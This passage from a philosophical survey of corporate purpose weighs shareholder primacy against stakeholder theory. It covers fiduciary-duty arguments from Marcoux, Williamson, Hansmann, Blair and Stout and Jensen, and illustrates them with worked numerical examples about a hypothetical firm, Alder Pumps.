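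In *Times of Insight*, Goodpaster (2022) later complains that both sides of the debate talked about satisfying people's interests without asking which interests were worth satisfying. He gives the example of a company selling extremely violent video games, which may please its shareholders and customers while harming young players. His point applies to both shareholder primacy and stakeholder theory, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one.

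### Marcoux's argument from vulnerability

In *A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory*, Marcoux (2003) argued against Boatright that the duty to shareholders is a moral requirement, whatever public policy favors. He based this claim on the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that we have special duties to people who are especially vulnerable to us.

1. When one person takes control of another's affairs and comes to know more about them than she does, he must act as her fiduciary.
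2. Shareholders give managers control of their investment, and managers know far more about the business than they do.
3. So managers must act as the shareholders' fiduciaries.
4. A fiduciary puts his beneficiary's interests first, which nobody can do for two parties whose interests conflict.
5. So managers cannot also be fiduciaries for the other stakeholders.

Doctors and lawyers are the obvious examples. A patient under anesthetic can't supervise her surgeon, and she may not discover a mistake until long afterward. Marcoux denied that the surgeon's duty of loyalty comes from his greater knowledge of medicine. If the best lawyer in the world hired another lawyer to represent her, he would still owe her loyalty. She would be vulnerable because he could act in her name, in ways she might find hard to undo, and would learn things about the case that she didn't know.

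Marcoux's conclusion is compatible with managers having extensive duties to workers and neighbors. He allowed that these might include duties to help people as well as to leave them alone, but he treated all of them as limits on the pursuit of shareholders' interests, as Langtry's tinged stockholder theory does.

### Fiduciaries with several beneficiaries

Marcoux defined loyalty so strictly because a fiduciary who put his beneficiary's interests ahead of his own, but not ahead of anyone else's, would have no special relationship with her. He would only have promised everyone to be unselfish. A lawyer certainly can't represent both sides in a lawsuit, because helping one side means defeating the other.

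But many fiduciaries serve people whose interests conflict only partly. Suppose a man leaves $1 million in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the capital to his children when she dies. Bonds paying 5 percent would give the widow $50,000 a year, but inflation would erode what the children received. Shares paying dividends of 2 percent would give her only $20,000 a year, though the capital would probably grow. The law requires the trustee to be impartial between them, so he might buy some bonds and some shares. The trustees of a pension fund have a similar problem when retired members want safe payments now and younger members want growth.

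Von Kriegstein adds the case of parents, who seem to have a fiduciary duty to each of their children. He suggests that a fiduciary might only have to disregard his own interests and give extra weight to those of his beneficiaries. That answers Marcoux's worry about promising everyone to be unselfish, since outsiders would not receive the extra weight.

Even directors who serve only shareholders have several beneficiaries. One Alder shareholder may want a large dividend this year while another wants a new machine. If nobody could be loyal to people with conflicting interests, directors could not be loyal to the shareholders as a group. Marcoux raised a milder version of this problem in a note, where he observed that a personal injury lawyer may have 200 to 300 cases at once, and that working on one client's case leaves her less time for the others. He left the problem for later work.

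He could argue that the widow's trustee, unlike Alder's managers, has a document that sets out what each beneficiary gets. It gives the widow the income and the children the capital, so a judge has some basis for deciding whether the trustee has treated them fairly. Evan and Freeman named five groups but didn't specify each one's share. This is a serious practical objection to making managers the fiduciaries of all five, but it doesn't make loyalty to more than one of them impossible in principle.

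### An investor and a machinist

Marcoux's argument also requires shareholders to be vulnerable in a way that other stakeholders are not. Consider a retired teacher who has spread $200,000 evenly over 100 companies and holds 200 Alder shares worth $2,000. Compare her with a machinist who has worked at Alder for twenty years, in a town with no other large employer.

| | Investor | Machinist |
|---|---|---|
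| What a decision by managers could cost | At most $2,000, or 1 percent of her savings | Perhaps $8,000 a year in pay and $50,000 off the value of his house |
| Time needed to leave | Seconds | Months, and he may have to move |
| What Alder has promised | No fixed payment | Wages for his work, but no job for life |
| What managers may know first | That profits have fallen | That the factory will close |
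| Votes for the board | 200 out of a million | None |

The machinist plainly has more to lose, but Marcoux replies that shareholders are vulnerable in a different way, because they can't easily tell when managers have failed them. If Alder doesn't pay the machinist on Friday, he knows it and can sue. Marcoux makes the same point about a lender, who hands over all the money at the start but can see whether the interest arrives. The investor has no agreed payment to check, and managers who waste $1 million may not have broken any specific promise to her. Loewenstein and Geyer's *Shareholder Primacy and the Moral Obligation of Directors* draws a similar contrast between shareholders, who depend on directors for a return, and workers and suppliers, whose rights come from contracts. The law professor Jonathan Macey, whom Laby quotes, regards fiduciary duties as a way to fill in the terms that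 shareholders' contracts leave out.

The machinist's contract has gaps too, since it covers his wages but not his firm-specific investment in learning to repair Alder's casting machines. The managers control whether he benefits from that investment, and they may plan the closure for months before he hears about it. Von Kriegstein thinks such gaps are normal in employment. If a company could specify in advance everything it would need from a worker, it could hire an independent contractor for each task and would have little reason to employ anyone.

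Von Kriegstein uses this to reduce Marcoux's argument to absurdity. If incomplete contracts create fiduciary duties and managers can be loyal to only one group, then managers who already serve shareholders would do wrong by giving a machinist an ordinary job, because they would take on a second duty that they couldn't fulfill. Even promising promotion to workers who learn the casting machines would be like a lawyer agreeing to represent both sides.

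Marcoux could say instead that managers owe fiduciary duties only to whichever group is most vulnerable. Von Kriegstein imagines a doctor who tells his patient that her insurance company has turned out to be more vulnerable to him than she is, so he will now treat her with its interests in mind. Nobody who thought her vulnerability entitled her to his loyalty would accept this.

Marcoux gives a better answer in a note. Even if workers' investments in a company make them vulnerable, he asks why this should entitle them to have the company run on their behalf. It might entitle them only to notice or severance pay. This seems right about the machinist, whom a year's pay might protect well. But von Kriegstein asks the same question about shareholders. The investor's vulnerability gives her a strong claim to honest accounts and to managers who don't enrich themselves at her expense. It is much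 less clear why her vulnerability should oblige managers to choose a closure that saves $1 million over a change of shifts that saves half as much and keeps everyone employed.

The teacher's ability to sell her shares also makes her less like a patient, who has no similar way out of his illness, but it doesn't protect her completely. If managers conceal a lawsuit and the share price falls from $10 to $6 as soon as the news breaks, she loses $800 on her 200 shares before she can sell. Boatright also reports the economist Oliver Williamson's point that individual investors can escape by selling but shareholders as a class can't. Every seller needs a buyer, who then depends on the same managers. Spreading her money over 100 companies protects the teacher better than a quick sale does, and the machinist has no equivalent protection because he can't work for 100 employers.

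Von Kriegstein's own explanation of Marcoux's mistake is that investors choose to be vulnerable. A sick person needs a doctor, but someone with savings doesn't have to buy shares and can lend the money to a company for a fixed return instead. He suggests that vulnerability morally requires a fiduciary only when people can't avoid being vulnerable. This is too strict, because a woman who could have left her savings in a bank is still entitled to loyalty from the financial adviser she hires. But the adviser's agreement to act for her explains his duty better than her vulnerability does. Von Kriegstein says much the same about the excellent lawyer who hires another lawyer. Alder's managers have usually made no such agreement with the teacher, who bought her shares from a stranger.

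Von Kriegstein doubts that anyone will find a feature that sets shareholders far enough apart from workers, lenders and suppliers to justify managers being loyal only to shareholders. He still thinks managers may put shareholders first while respecting everyone else's rights, and that there may be good reason to require this if companies run that way leave people in general better off.

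## The economic case for shareholder control

Even if managers owe shareholders no special loyalty, companies might work better for everyone when shareholders choose the board. Many economists and legal scholars think so, and their arguments do not require shareholders to own the company. These scholars treat control as a job that somebody has to do, and ask which group would do it best at the lowest cost. They usually pick the shareholders, because shareholders receive only what is left after everyone else has been paid, their contracts promise them very little, and they mostly want the same thing as one another.

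### The incentive to decide well

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked why people who work in teams usually have a boss. Suppose ten machinists build pumps together and divide the proceeds equally. If one of them takes a two-hour lunch, the team earns $500 less, but his share falls by only $50, so he takes the lunch if the time off is worth $100 to him. If all ten do the same, each loses $500 in exchange for time off worth $100. Nobody can tell from a finished pump who slacked, so the team can't simply dock that person's pay.

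Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to have one person watch the others. She would be tempted to slack too, so everyone else gets a fixed wage and she keeps whatever remains. If an afternoon of slacking costs the team $500, she bears the whole loss.

Alder's shareholders don't watch anyone work, but in 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied similar reasoning to investors and managers. A manager who owns all of a company's shares and spends $10,000 of its money on office furniture bears the whole cost. If she has sold 95 percent of the shares, she bears $500 and the new shareholders bear the rest, so they have a reason to check her accounts, tie her pay to profits and dismiss her if necessary. Economists call the cost of these precautions, plus the waste they fail to prevent, "agency costs."

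Easterbrook and Fischel used the same idea to explain why shareholders have the vote. In *The Argument from the Residual*, Hayden and Bodie criticize this reasoning, which they summarize as the claim that shareholders have the best incentives to decide for the whole firm because they receive the marginal gains (what each further decision adds). Suppose a new furnace would cost Alder $300,000 and save it $400,000. The bank would still get its interest and the foundry its price, so the shareholders would gain the whole $100,000. If the furnace saved only $200,000, they would lose $100,000. As long as nobody else's position changes, a decision is good for the shareholders exactly when it raises the total for everyone combined.

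Other groups might make worse decisions. If Alder's bank chose the board, it would gain nothing from a successful furnace and might lose part of its loan if an expensive one failed, so it would prefer Alder to keep its cash. Boatright explains in a 1996 article, *Business ethics and the theory of the firm*, that people with fixed claims tend to favor decisions that protect those claims and pass up some profitable ventures, and that managers avoid ventures that threaten their own power. On this view, control is also worth more to shareholders than to anyone else, so the other groups do better to bargain for secure payments and leave control to the shareholders.

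This argument describes the incentives of shareholders as a group. A teacher with 200 of Alder's million shares would gain $20 from the good furnace, which is hardly worth an hour spent reading about it. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) points out that scattered shareholders tend to vote for whatever the managers recommend. An engineer with 400,000 shares would gain $40,000 and would read the proposal carefully. The argument is therefore most convincing for a company with at least one large shareholder.

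### When shareholders gain at others' expense

It also requires that nobody else's position changes, which is often not the case. Suppose a company owes its lenders $50 million and has time for one project before the debt falls due. A safe project would certainly yield $60 million. A risky one has an equal chance of yielding $100 million or nothing. If it failed, the shareholders would owe nothing because they have limited liability.

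| Project | Total | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Risky, if it succeeds | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Risky, if it fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Risky, on average | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The safe project is worth $10 million more in total, but the shareholders expect $25 million from the risky one and only $10 million from the safe one. If they control the board and care only about their own returns, the company will choose the risky project.

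The shareholders' incentive to choose the risky project grows with the company's debt. If the company owes D million dollars, where D is no more than 60, the safe project leaves the shareholders 60 − D million dollars and the risky one leaves them (100 − D)/2 million on average. The first amount is larger only when D is less than 20, so with a debt of $10 million they would choose the safe project.

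Giving the lenders control would not solve the problem. If success would bring in $160 million instead of $100 million, the risky project would be worth $80 million on average. The company ought to try it, at least if it can judge projects by their average return. The lenders would still expect only $25 million from it, so they would insist on the safe project.

Lenders can often protect themselves beforehand, and shareholders have a reason to let them. Leaving interest aside, a lender who expected the company to gamble would lend only $25 million in return for a promise to repay $50 million. The shareholders would then get $25 million less from the loan and gain only $15 million from choosing the risky project, so they would be better off accepting a loan contract that forbids it. Jensen and Meckling discussed this conflict in the same 1976 paper, so defenders of the residual-claim argument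 have known about it from the start. As Boatright notes, some bondholders have a contractual right to vote on certain risky ventures, and creditors take control when a company is in distress.

Sometimes no contract gives enough protection. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, gives the example of early American life insurance. A customer might pay premiums for forty years before the company owed his family anything. In the meantime, an investor-owned insurer could gamble the money or pay it out as dividends. Until states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only companies owned by their policyholders could sell such policies.

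Workers and neighbors may have even less protection than lenders. Suppose Alder's move to a new site saves $1 million a year but leaves each of the 100 machinists $12,000 a year worse off. The shareholders gain $1 million a year, even though shareholders and machinists together lose $200,000. Asher, Mahoney and Mahoney (2005), in *Towards a Property Rights Foundation for a Stakeholder Theory of the Firm*, conclude that shareholders are not the only residual claimants, since other people also have a significant interest in whether a firm succeeds. They quote Stout, who called the residual-claim argument for shareholder primacy "a naked assertion". They would measure what a company creates by adding up everything people receive from it beyond what they could get elsewhere. On that measure, union members' extra wages count as much as a dividend, and Alder creates nothing by moving money between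 them.

Defenders can reply that contracts and laws should first settle what everyone else receives, and that shareholders will then decide well within those limits. This is a reasonable answer where the limits work, so the case for shareholder control depends on how well other people can protect themselves.

### The least complete contract

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) thought that shareholders were the people least able to protect themselves. Marcoux bases a moral duty on a similar vulnerability, but Williamson saw it as a practical problem that raises the price of capital. He explained it by imagining that workers start a company and hire everything else they need.

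Suppose a group of machinists sets up such a company. A landlord rents them a building at the usual price, because she can let it to someone else if they fail. A supplier who has to make special tooling for them asks for a cancellation fee. They still need $10 million for foundations, designs and machines that will suit only their own pumps. No contract clause can protect that money well, because it is spent across the whole business and no particular asset secures it, so investors might lend it only at 15 percent. The machinists then let the investors elect a board of directors, which can watch the managers and replace them in a crisis. If the investors now accept an expected return of 9 percent, the machinists save $600,000 a year.

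Williamson concluded that investors acquire control "not by history but by logic," and that even workers who began with all the power would sell it to investors. He was replying partly to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who saw no reason why directors elected by employees should choose worse managers than directors elected by banks and insurance companies. Williamson answered that workers can usually negotiate protections suited to their own jobs, whereas shareholders have almost no protection besides control of the board.

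He reserved voting seats for people in the shareholders' position, but thought that workers, or a supplier with a large investment in the company, might sometimes sit on the board to get information. One of his examples shows why. Suppose the water utility orders pumps from Alder but refuses to pay a fee if it cancels. Alder's managers, whose pay rises with profits, agree in return for a higher price. If the utility takes the pumps, the managers collect large bonuses. If it cancels, they ask the machinists to accept a pay cut to save their jobs, and the machinists agree because their skills are worth little elsewhere. The machinists had signed a sensible contract, but the managers' later contract with the utility exposed them to a new risk.

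Information would help the machinists anticipate this but not prevent it, and they might find that their contract was almost as incomplete as the shareholders'. Williamson's argument is persuasive for a company that needs a lot of money for equipment it can't resell, but less so where workers have invested just as much in skills they can't use elsewhere.

### Freeman and Evan's answer to Williamson

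Freeman and Evan replied to Williamson in 1990 that shareholders can leave a company much more easily than he supposed, and Freeman, Wicks and Parmar repeat the point in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (2004). A machinist who wants to leave Alder has to find another job, but a shareholder can sell at once and invest the money elsewhere. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar concede that very large shareholders can't sell everything without pushing the price down, and suggest that these shareholders may have more in common with large suppliers and customers than people assume.

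Freeman and colleagues also argued that other groups seem to have cheap and effective contracts partly because outsiders bear some of the cost. An American worker whose employer retaliates against him for joining a union can complain to the National Labor Relations Board, and taxpayers fund the investigation. If we count only what Alder and its machinists spend, their contract looks inexpensive. If we add the public's share, some other arrangement might be cheaper, including one that gives workers a part in governance. Freeman and colleagues would like the parties to a contract to pay for its safeguards themselves.

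Defenders of shareholder control have a good argument that selling does not protect shareholders from a loss already reflected in the share price. Suppose Alder's managers raise their own pay by $200,000 a year indefinitely, and investors want a 10 percent return. The company is now worth $2 million less, so a $10 share falls to $8 as soon as the news is out. The teacher can sell her 200 shares immediately, but she gets $1,600 for them instead of $2,000. The buyer gets a fair return at the new price, so the entire future cost falls on whoever held the shares when the news came out, however quickly they sell. Williamson similarly noted that a mutual fund's investors can take out their part of a collection of separately priced securities, whereas the price of a manufacturer's shares depends on its own prospects.

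Shareholders can't all escape by selling. Blair and Stout observe that if they all tried at once, they would lose a significant part of their investment. Freeman and Evan were right that an individual shareholder can leave a company more easily than a machinist can, and so avoid whatever the managers do next, but they did not show that shareholders as a group can do without some control over the managers.

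The point about outsiders is harder to assess. Taxpayers also fund the regulators who police company accounts, and Freeman, Wicks and Parmar mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened financial reporting to protect shareholders. They take this to show that shareholders and other stakeholders are in the same position. Their argument weakens Williamson's claim that shareholders need unique treatment, but it doesn't include an estimate of what a different arrangement would cost. A workers' director might prevent some disputes that now go to a public agency, but she might also slow down decisions, and the delays could cost more than running the agency.

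### The cost of deciding together

Hansmann turned this kind of comparison into a general method. He asks which group can most cheaply hold the right to control a firm together with the right to its net earnings. A group that controls the firm no longer has to fear that the firm will exploit it, which saves the cost of protecting it by contract. But control has costs of its own, since the group must supervise managers, bear risk and reach decisions. Hansmann would therefore give control to the group j for which the following sum is smallest:

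Total cost = O(j) + K(1, j) + K(2, j) + … + K(n, j)

O(j) is what it costs group j to exercise control, and K(i, j) is the cost of contracting with group i when group j is in control. Below is an example of the sum for Alder, with invented figures in thousands of dollars a year.

| Who controls Alder | Exercising control | Contracts with investors | Contracts with workers | Contracts with customers | Total |
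|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 300 | 0 | 250 | 50 | 600 |
| Workers | 500 | 400 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Customers | 450 | 400 | 250 | 0 | 1,100 |

The method does not favor investors in advance. A law firm needs little outside money, so the cost of its contracts with investors might fall to 50. Its partners do similar work, so the cost of workers' control might fall to 150. With another 50 for contracts with clients, control by the lawyers would cost 250 in total.

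The investors' advantage in the first column comes largely from their agreement with one another. Suppose that Alder must choose between moving the factory, changing the shifts and developing a new pump, and that investors, workers and customers have one vote each. Investors prefer the move, then the shift change, then the new pump. Workers prefer the shift change, then the new pump, then the move. Customers prefer the new pump, then the move, which lowers prices, then the shift change, which slows deliveries. The move then beats the shift change, the shift change beats the new pump, and the new pump beats the move, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result, and each group has reason to spend its time on deals and maneuvers.

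If the voters are shareholders who all want the highest share price, they may disagree about which plan will achieve it, but better information can settle that. Blair and Stout, who reject much of the case for shareholder primacy, accept this point. They cite Hansmann's earlier work and predict "chaos and politicking" if creditors, executives and workers each voted for their own candidates. (Jensen later argued that managers, too, need a single objective.)

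Shareholders sometimes disagree, however. The filter would cost Alder $400,000 a year and save the farms downstream $600,000. Suppose a large investment fund holds 5 percent of Alder and 5 percent of the companies that own the farms. The filter would cost the fund $20,000 and save it $30,000, so the fund would favor it. A founder who holds 20 percent of Alder and no farmland would lose $80,000 and gain nothing. Simkovic (2024) proposes giving extra votes to people who own enough that their claim on profits roughly matches their exposure to the harm that companies cause. These people would have a reason to weigh profit and harm properly.

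Even shareholders who want the same thing have to coordinate. *Principal Costs*, an article by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire, weighs the cost of investors' conflicts and duplicated effort against the cost of managers' disloyalty. A firm can reduce investors' conflicts and duplicated effort by giving managers more freedom, or reduce disloyalty by giving them less. This helps explain why Alder's shareholders elect directors but don't vote on decisions about furnaces.

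The difficulty of making decisions collectively is a good reason to have one group elect the board. It is a weaker reason for directors to serve only that group, since shareholders could elect a board whose duties included compensating the machinists. The argument applies better to listed companies whose shareholders mostly want a higher share price than to companies where a founder, a government and a pension fund hold large blocks and want different things.

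### Firm-specific investment and the neutral board

Blair and Stout accepted that shareholders should do the voting but denied that boards exist mainly for their benefit. Their theory starts from firm-specific investments, such as a machinist's skill at repairing Alder's casting machines. Suppose learning the skill would cost him $10,000 in time and effort, and the skill would be worth $30,000 to Alder and nothing elsewhere. If he expects Alder to keep the whole $30,000 by holding down his pay, he won't learn the skill, and together they miss a net gain of $20,000. If he could rely on getting half of the $30,000, he would gain $5,000 after his costs and Alder would gain $15,000.

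Alder would gladly promise him $15,000, but the promise is hard to write into a contract because a court can't easily tell whether he learned the skill well, or whether a machine broke down through his carelessness or bad luck. If a training course were all he needed, Alder could solve the problem by paying for one itself. But learning the skill takes years of close attention, which is harder to buy because nobody can measure it.

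If the shareholders have to invest too, giving the machinist control would only shift the problem to them. Suppose his skill is useless without $10,000 worth of tools that fit only Alder's machines. The two investments cost $20,000 and produce $30,000. Whichever side decides how to divide the $30,000, the other won't invest. If they leave the division until later, each may spend $6,000 fighting over it, leaving $9,000 each, less than the $10,000 each put in. Agreeing in advance to an equal split avoids the fight, but gives each side the same temptation to slack as the ten machinists at lunch. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when nobody can observe individual effort, no rule for dividing everything a team produces will remove that temptation.

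The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales suggested that both sides might do better to give control to an outsider who has made neither investment. Blair and Stout argued that the board of a listed company is such an outsider. Investors, managers and workers give their contributions to the company, which holds the assets, and the board makes the final decisions about who does what and who gets what. If the machinist and the shareholders each trust the board to give them more than $10,000, both will invest. The directors need not settle every dispute themselves, because people who know that a dispute may go to a board with only a rough grasp of the details have a good reason to settle it first.

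On this theory, people submit to a boss for their own benefit. Blair and Stout borrow an example from the economist Steven Cheung, who described teams of laborers in pre-communist China who pulled boats upriver and hired a man to whip any of them who slackened. Those who submit really do give up control, even if they founded the company. Steve Jobs helped start Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had taken away his daily management duties.

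Under the theory, shareholders have a selfish reason to want a board that won't always take their side. If Alder has a record of closing factories as soon as its workers have learned their skills, new workers will demand higher wages or learn only skills they could use elsewhere. *Specific Investment and Corporate Law* adds that shareholders may also try to exploit one another, and that a board no group controls can help prevent this.

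Only shareholders elect boards, which is awkward for a theory that boards are neutral. Blair and Stout admit the difficulty and offer several replies. Scattered shareholders rarely remove a board. Somebody has to choose the directors, and shareholders are the least likely to quarrel among themselves. A rising share price is often a sign that the whole enterprise is doing well. Shareholders also lack the daily contact through which workers and lenders can press their case, and votes make up for this.

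These are good reasons to let shareholders vote, but they do little to reassure the machinist, who has to predict how the board will treat him after he has learned the skill. If an investor can buy a majority of the shares and replace the directors, a promise of fair treatment may last only as long as the present board does. Blair and Stout do not claim that he will get a fair share even if the board stays. To stay in the team, he needs only slightly more than he could earn elsewhere. Freeman would want him to get more than that, but Blair and Stout think that political power may determine whether he does.

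The theory also leaves directors a great deal of freedom, and Blair and Stout accept that some will misuse it. They argue that a wasteful board may still be better than none. If the directors waste half of the $10,000 that the two investments create, $5,000 remains, but without a trusted board neither side would have invested. In *Team Production Revisited*, Bratton (2021) reviews the theory favorably and stresses its claim that companies must keep some independence from markets to be productive.

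### Which companies suit shareholder control

Because these arguments depend on circumstances, they support shareholder control in some companies and count against it in others.

| Argument | Companies it fits well | Companies it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Those paid last decide best | Solvent firms with little debt and an attentive large shareholder | Firms close to failure, or able to push costs onto others |
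| Shareholders have the least complete contracts | Manufacturers with costly equipment that they can't resell | Consultancies and other firms that need little outside capital |
| Shareholders agree most | Listed firms whose investors mostly want a higher price | Firms whose large shareholders have different aims |
| A neutral board protects everyone's investment | Listed firms with scattered shareholders and skilled, long-serving staff | Family firms, where the owners control the board |

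Blair and Stout argued that in a family firm, a few people usually supply the money, run the business and choose the directors, so no neutral party stands between them and their workers. They suggested that a firm's founders may sell shares to the public partly to reassure other people whose investments the founders need.

Hansmann regards an ordinary company as a kind of cooperative whose members supply capital, and he lists many successful firms whose members supply or buy something else. American farmers set up marketing cooperatives because they faced a few powerful buyers. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks, but they hesitated to invest in a system whose owner might exploit them later, so Bank of America eventually sold it to them. Asher and colleagues think that shareholder control is also an increasingly poor fit for firms whose main asset is their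 employees' knowledge, such as software companies, because shareholders may be left with little of value if those employees leave.

Some economists infer from the success of investor-controlled companies that investor control must be efficient, since firms with a better arrangement would have driven them out. Hansmann accepts a version of this argument for countries where firms can easily change who controls them and where law and taxes do not strongly favor one form of control. He thinks the United States comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. But competition rewards arrangements that keep costs low for the people who make the contracts. A company can outlast its rivals even if it pollutes a river or closes its factory before the machinists have recouped their investment in their skills.

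## How managers are to decide when stakeholders' interests conflict

A board that only shareholders elect could still have a duty to serve workers and customers. Michael Jensen, who had written about agency costs with Meckling in 1976, objected in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (first published in 2001) that such a board would have no way to decide what to do. Unlike Marcoux's worry about divided loyalty, this objection applies even to a manager who sincerely wants to be fair to everyone. She can't maximize two things at once unless they always rise and fall together, so she has to know how much of one group's gain is worth giving up for another's. Jensen complained that stakeholder theorists had declined to specify that tradeoff.

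### Jensen's single objective

Suppose Alder Pumps can afford only one of three plans: moving the factory, changing the shifts or developing a new pump. The table gives each plan's value to three groups, in thousands of dollars a year, compared with making no change. The last three columns add up these values under different weights.

| Plan | Shareholders | Workers | Customers | Equal weights | Shareholders count double | Workers count double |
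|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the factory | 1,000 | −800 | 200 | 400 | 1,400 | −400 |
| Change the shifts | 500 | 200 | −100 | 600 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Develop a new pump | 100 | 50 | 500 | 650 | 750 | 700 |

Each plan wins under one set of weights, so an instruction to serve all three groups rules out none of the plans. Small differences in the weights can change which plan wins. If a dollar gained by workers counts as $1.30, the new pump narrowly beats the shift change, but if it counts as $1.40, the shift change wins. A chief executive who wanted the new pump because she had designed it could say that she had used the lower figure, and nobody could show otherwise. Jensen therefore thought that a manager with several objectives can't be held accountable for any of them.

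Jensen's remedy was "enlightened value maximization". Managers use the methods of stakeholder theory to learn what workers, customers and others want, but settle every trade-off by choosing what adds most to the company's long-run value. This includes the value of its debt as well as its shares, so a gamble that enriches shareholders by endangering lenders' money does not necessarily increase it. Under this rule, Alder should spend another dollar on its machinists whenever doing so adds at least a dollar to long-run value. If news of the closure would make skilled people wary of Alder and cost it $600,000 a year in extra recruitment and training, the shareholders' gain from the move would fall to $400,000, and a manager following Jensen's rule would change the shifts. Otherwise she would move the factory.

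Jensen was right that a manager needs some way to rank the plans, but this doesn't establish that she should rank them by value, because the column with equal weights is also a single objective. Lynn Stout's ideal rule, according to lecture notes on her *Bad and Not-So-Bad Arguments for Shareholder Primacy*, was to maximize the total benefit to everyone who takes part in the firm, which would favor the new pump. Jensen's further reasons for preferring value were that it makes society as a whole better off and that outsiders can measure it.

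The first reason depends on prices that reflect everyone's costs and benefits. Jensen knew that they often don't, and left pollution and monopoly to governments. But the Alder example involves neither, and the plan that is best for shareholders still has the smallest total. *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, a utilitarian critique from 2013, examines four linked arguments that pursuing shareholders' wealth maximizes welfare, and finds each of them quite weak. Rogge, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, adds that value maximization hides trade-offs without avoiding them. A manager who moves the factory when she could have changed the shifts takes $1 million a year from the machinists to give the shareholders another $500,000, and Jensen's rule lets her do so without stating how she weighs the machinists' loss against the shareholders' gain.

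The second reason is stronger, though nobody can observe long-run value directly. The share price is only investors' current estimate of it, and Jensen himself warned managers against chasing that price. Still, years of falling profits are hard to explain away, whereas a manager who may choose how to weight stakeholders' interests can always find weights under which she has succeeded. Stout, who opposed shareholder primacy, counted this reason among the "not so bad" arguments for it.

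### The exchange between Sundaram and Inkpen and Freeman, Wicks and Parmar

In 2004 the journal *Organization Science* published a debate on the same question. Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen gave five arguments for shareholder value in *The Corporate Objective Revisited*, and Freeman and colleagues replied by turning each one into an argument for stakeholder theory.

Sundaram and Inkpen argued that maximizing shareholder value is good for stakeholders. Freeman and colleagues answered that creating value for stakeholders is good for shareholders, because a company can earn profits only by making things people want to buy and offering jobs they want to take. They accepted that both statements could be true and saw no need to treat the theories as opposed. Both statements are true of Alder's new pump, which benefits all three groups, but they don't help a manager choose between the new pump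 and the shift change.

The second argument was about risk. Sundaram and Inkpen made the familiar point that groups other than the residual claimants tend to discourage bold ventures. Freeman and colleagues replied that every group benefits when the firm creates more value, and that customers and suppliers often help test new products and accept some of the risk. The water utility might well try out Alder's new pump at one of its stations in the hope of lower running costs. But the reply doesn't apply to groups like the bank, which don't share in a venture's success.

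They disagreed most sharply over the third argument, which was Jensen's. Sundaram and Inkpen held that having more than one objective makes a company difficult or impossible to govern. Freeman and colleagues thought that having a single objective does, because managers can't calculate how a new plant in Indonesia will affect operations in Paris, let alone Friday's share price, and may trust spurious figures instead of using their judgment. They also cited the old point, familiar from John Stuart Mill, that people who aim directly at happiness may miss it. Jensen could accept this, because what managers should think about at work is a separate question from how others should judge the results.

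Freeman and colleagues also feared that the single objective makes managers morally short-sighted, because a manager who believes her only duty is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to workers or suppliers. They gave the accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth as examples, while granting that defenders of shareholder value deplored them. Their claim is one for psychologists to test, and the scandals are poor evidence for it. Enron's shareholders lost nearly everything, so the case fits Jensen's worry about managers whom nobody could check equally well.

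Fourth, Sundaram and Inkpen argued that stakeholders can become shareholders more easily than shareholders can become stakeholders. Freeman and colleagues answered only that shareholders are already stakeholders. A better objection is that a machinist who owned 200 of Alder's million shares would still lose overall from the move, gaining $200 a year but losing $8,000 a year in pay. The fifth argument, that other groups can rely on contracts and courts, was close to Williamson's, and Freeman and colleagues again answered that shareholders can sell their shares.

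Sundaram and Inkpen concluded that the problems critics find in shareholder value would also arise if managers served other groups. Freeman and colleagues defended stakeholder theory in a similar way, saying that conflicts are not peculiar to it. They also offered a test, which is that managers must resolve conflicts in a way that keeps stakeholders from leaving the deal or using politics to take value for themselves. The rule is usable, but like Freeman's 1984 method, it gives little protection to people who can neither leave nor lobby.

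### Decisions that benefit everyone and decisions that don't

Freeman's side held that stakeholders' interests are joint over time. Whether this is true of a decision depends on the alternative we compare it with. The new pump benefits shareholders, workers and customers compared with carrying on as before, but it costs the shareholders $400,000 a year and the workers $150,000 compared with the shift change. Everyone can therefore agree that Alder should act and still disagree about which option it should choose.

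In some decisions, one option is best for everyone. If a cheap guard on a casting machine prevents both injuries and stoppages, the machinists, the shareholders and the customers waiting for pumps all want it. Managers miss opportunities like this when they don't ask the people who use the machines, and Freeman's advice is most useful in such cases.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that conflicts remain even after a company has adopted every policy of this kind. They imagine a company that already pays enough to attract and keep good workers, funds all the investment it needs and has money left for dividends. It could still raise wages by cutting the dividend. If Alder gave each of its 100 machinists another $2,000 a year, an 80-cent dividend would fall to 60 cents. Shareholders would lose money each year unless the raise brought in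 $200,000 of extra annual profit.

Some studies have found that companies with satisfied employees earn higher returns. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that these companies may have adopted just those generous policies that were profitable, so the findings don't show that further generosity would be profitable too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* also rejects the claim that looking after stakeholders will maximize shareholders' returns in the long run. If it always did, managers would not need stakeholder theory to choose between plans, because Jensen's rule would lead to the same choice.

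### Bebchuk and Tallarita on accountability

Bebchuk and Tallarita call themselves friends of stakeholders and want taxes, labor laws and consumer regulations to protect them. They object to relying on the discretion of directors, who would have to decide even who counts as a stakeholder. They ask whether a company that relocates a plant should consider the people who would get jobs at the new one. If Alder's new workers would gain $500,000 a year, counting them raises the move's total under equal weights from $400,000 to $900,000 and makes the move the best of the three plans. Managers can therefore choose whether to count the new workers based on whether they want to move.

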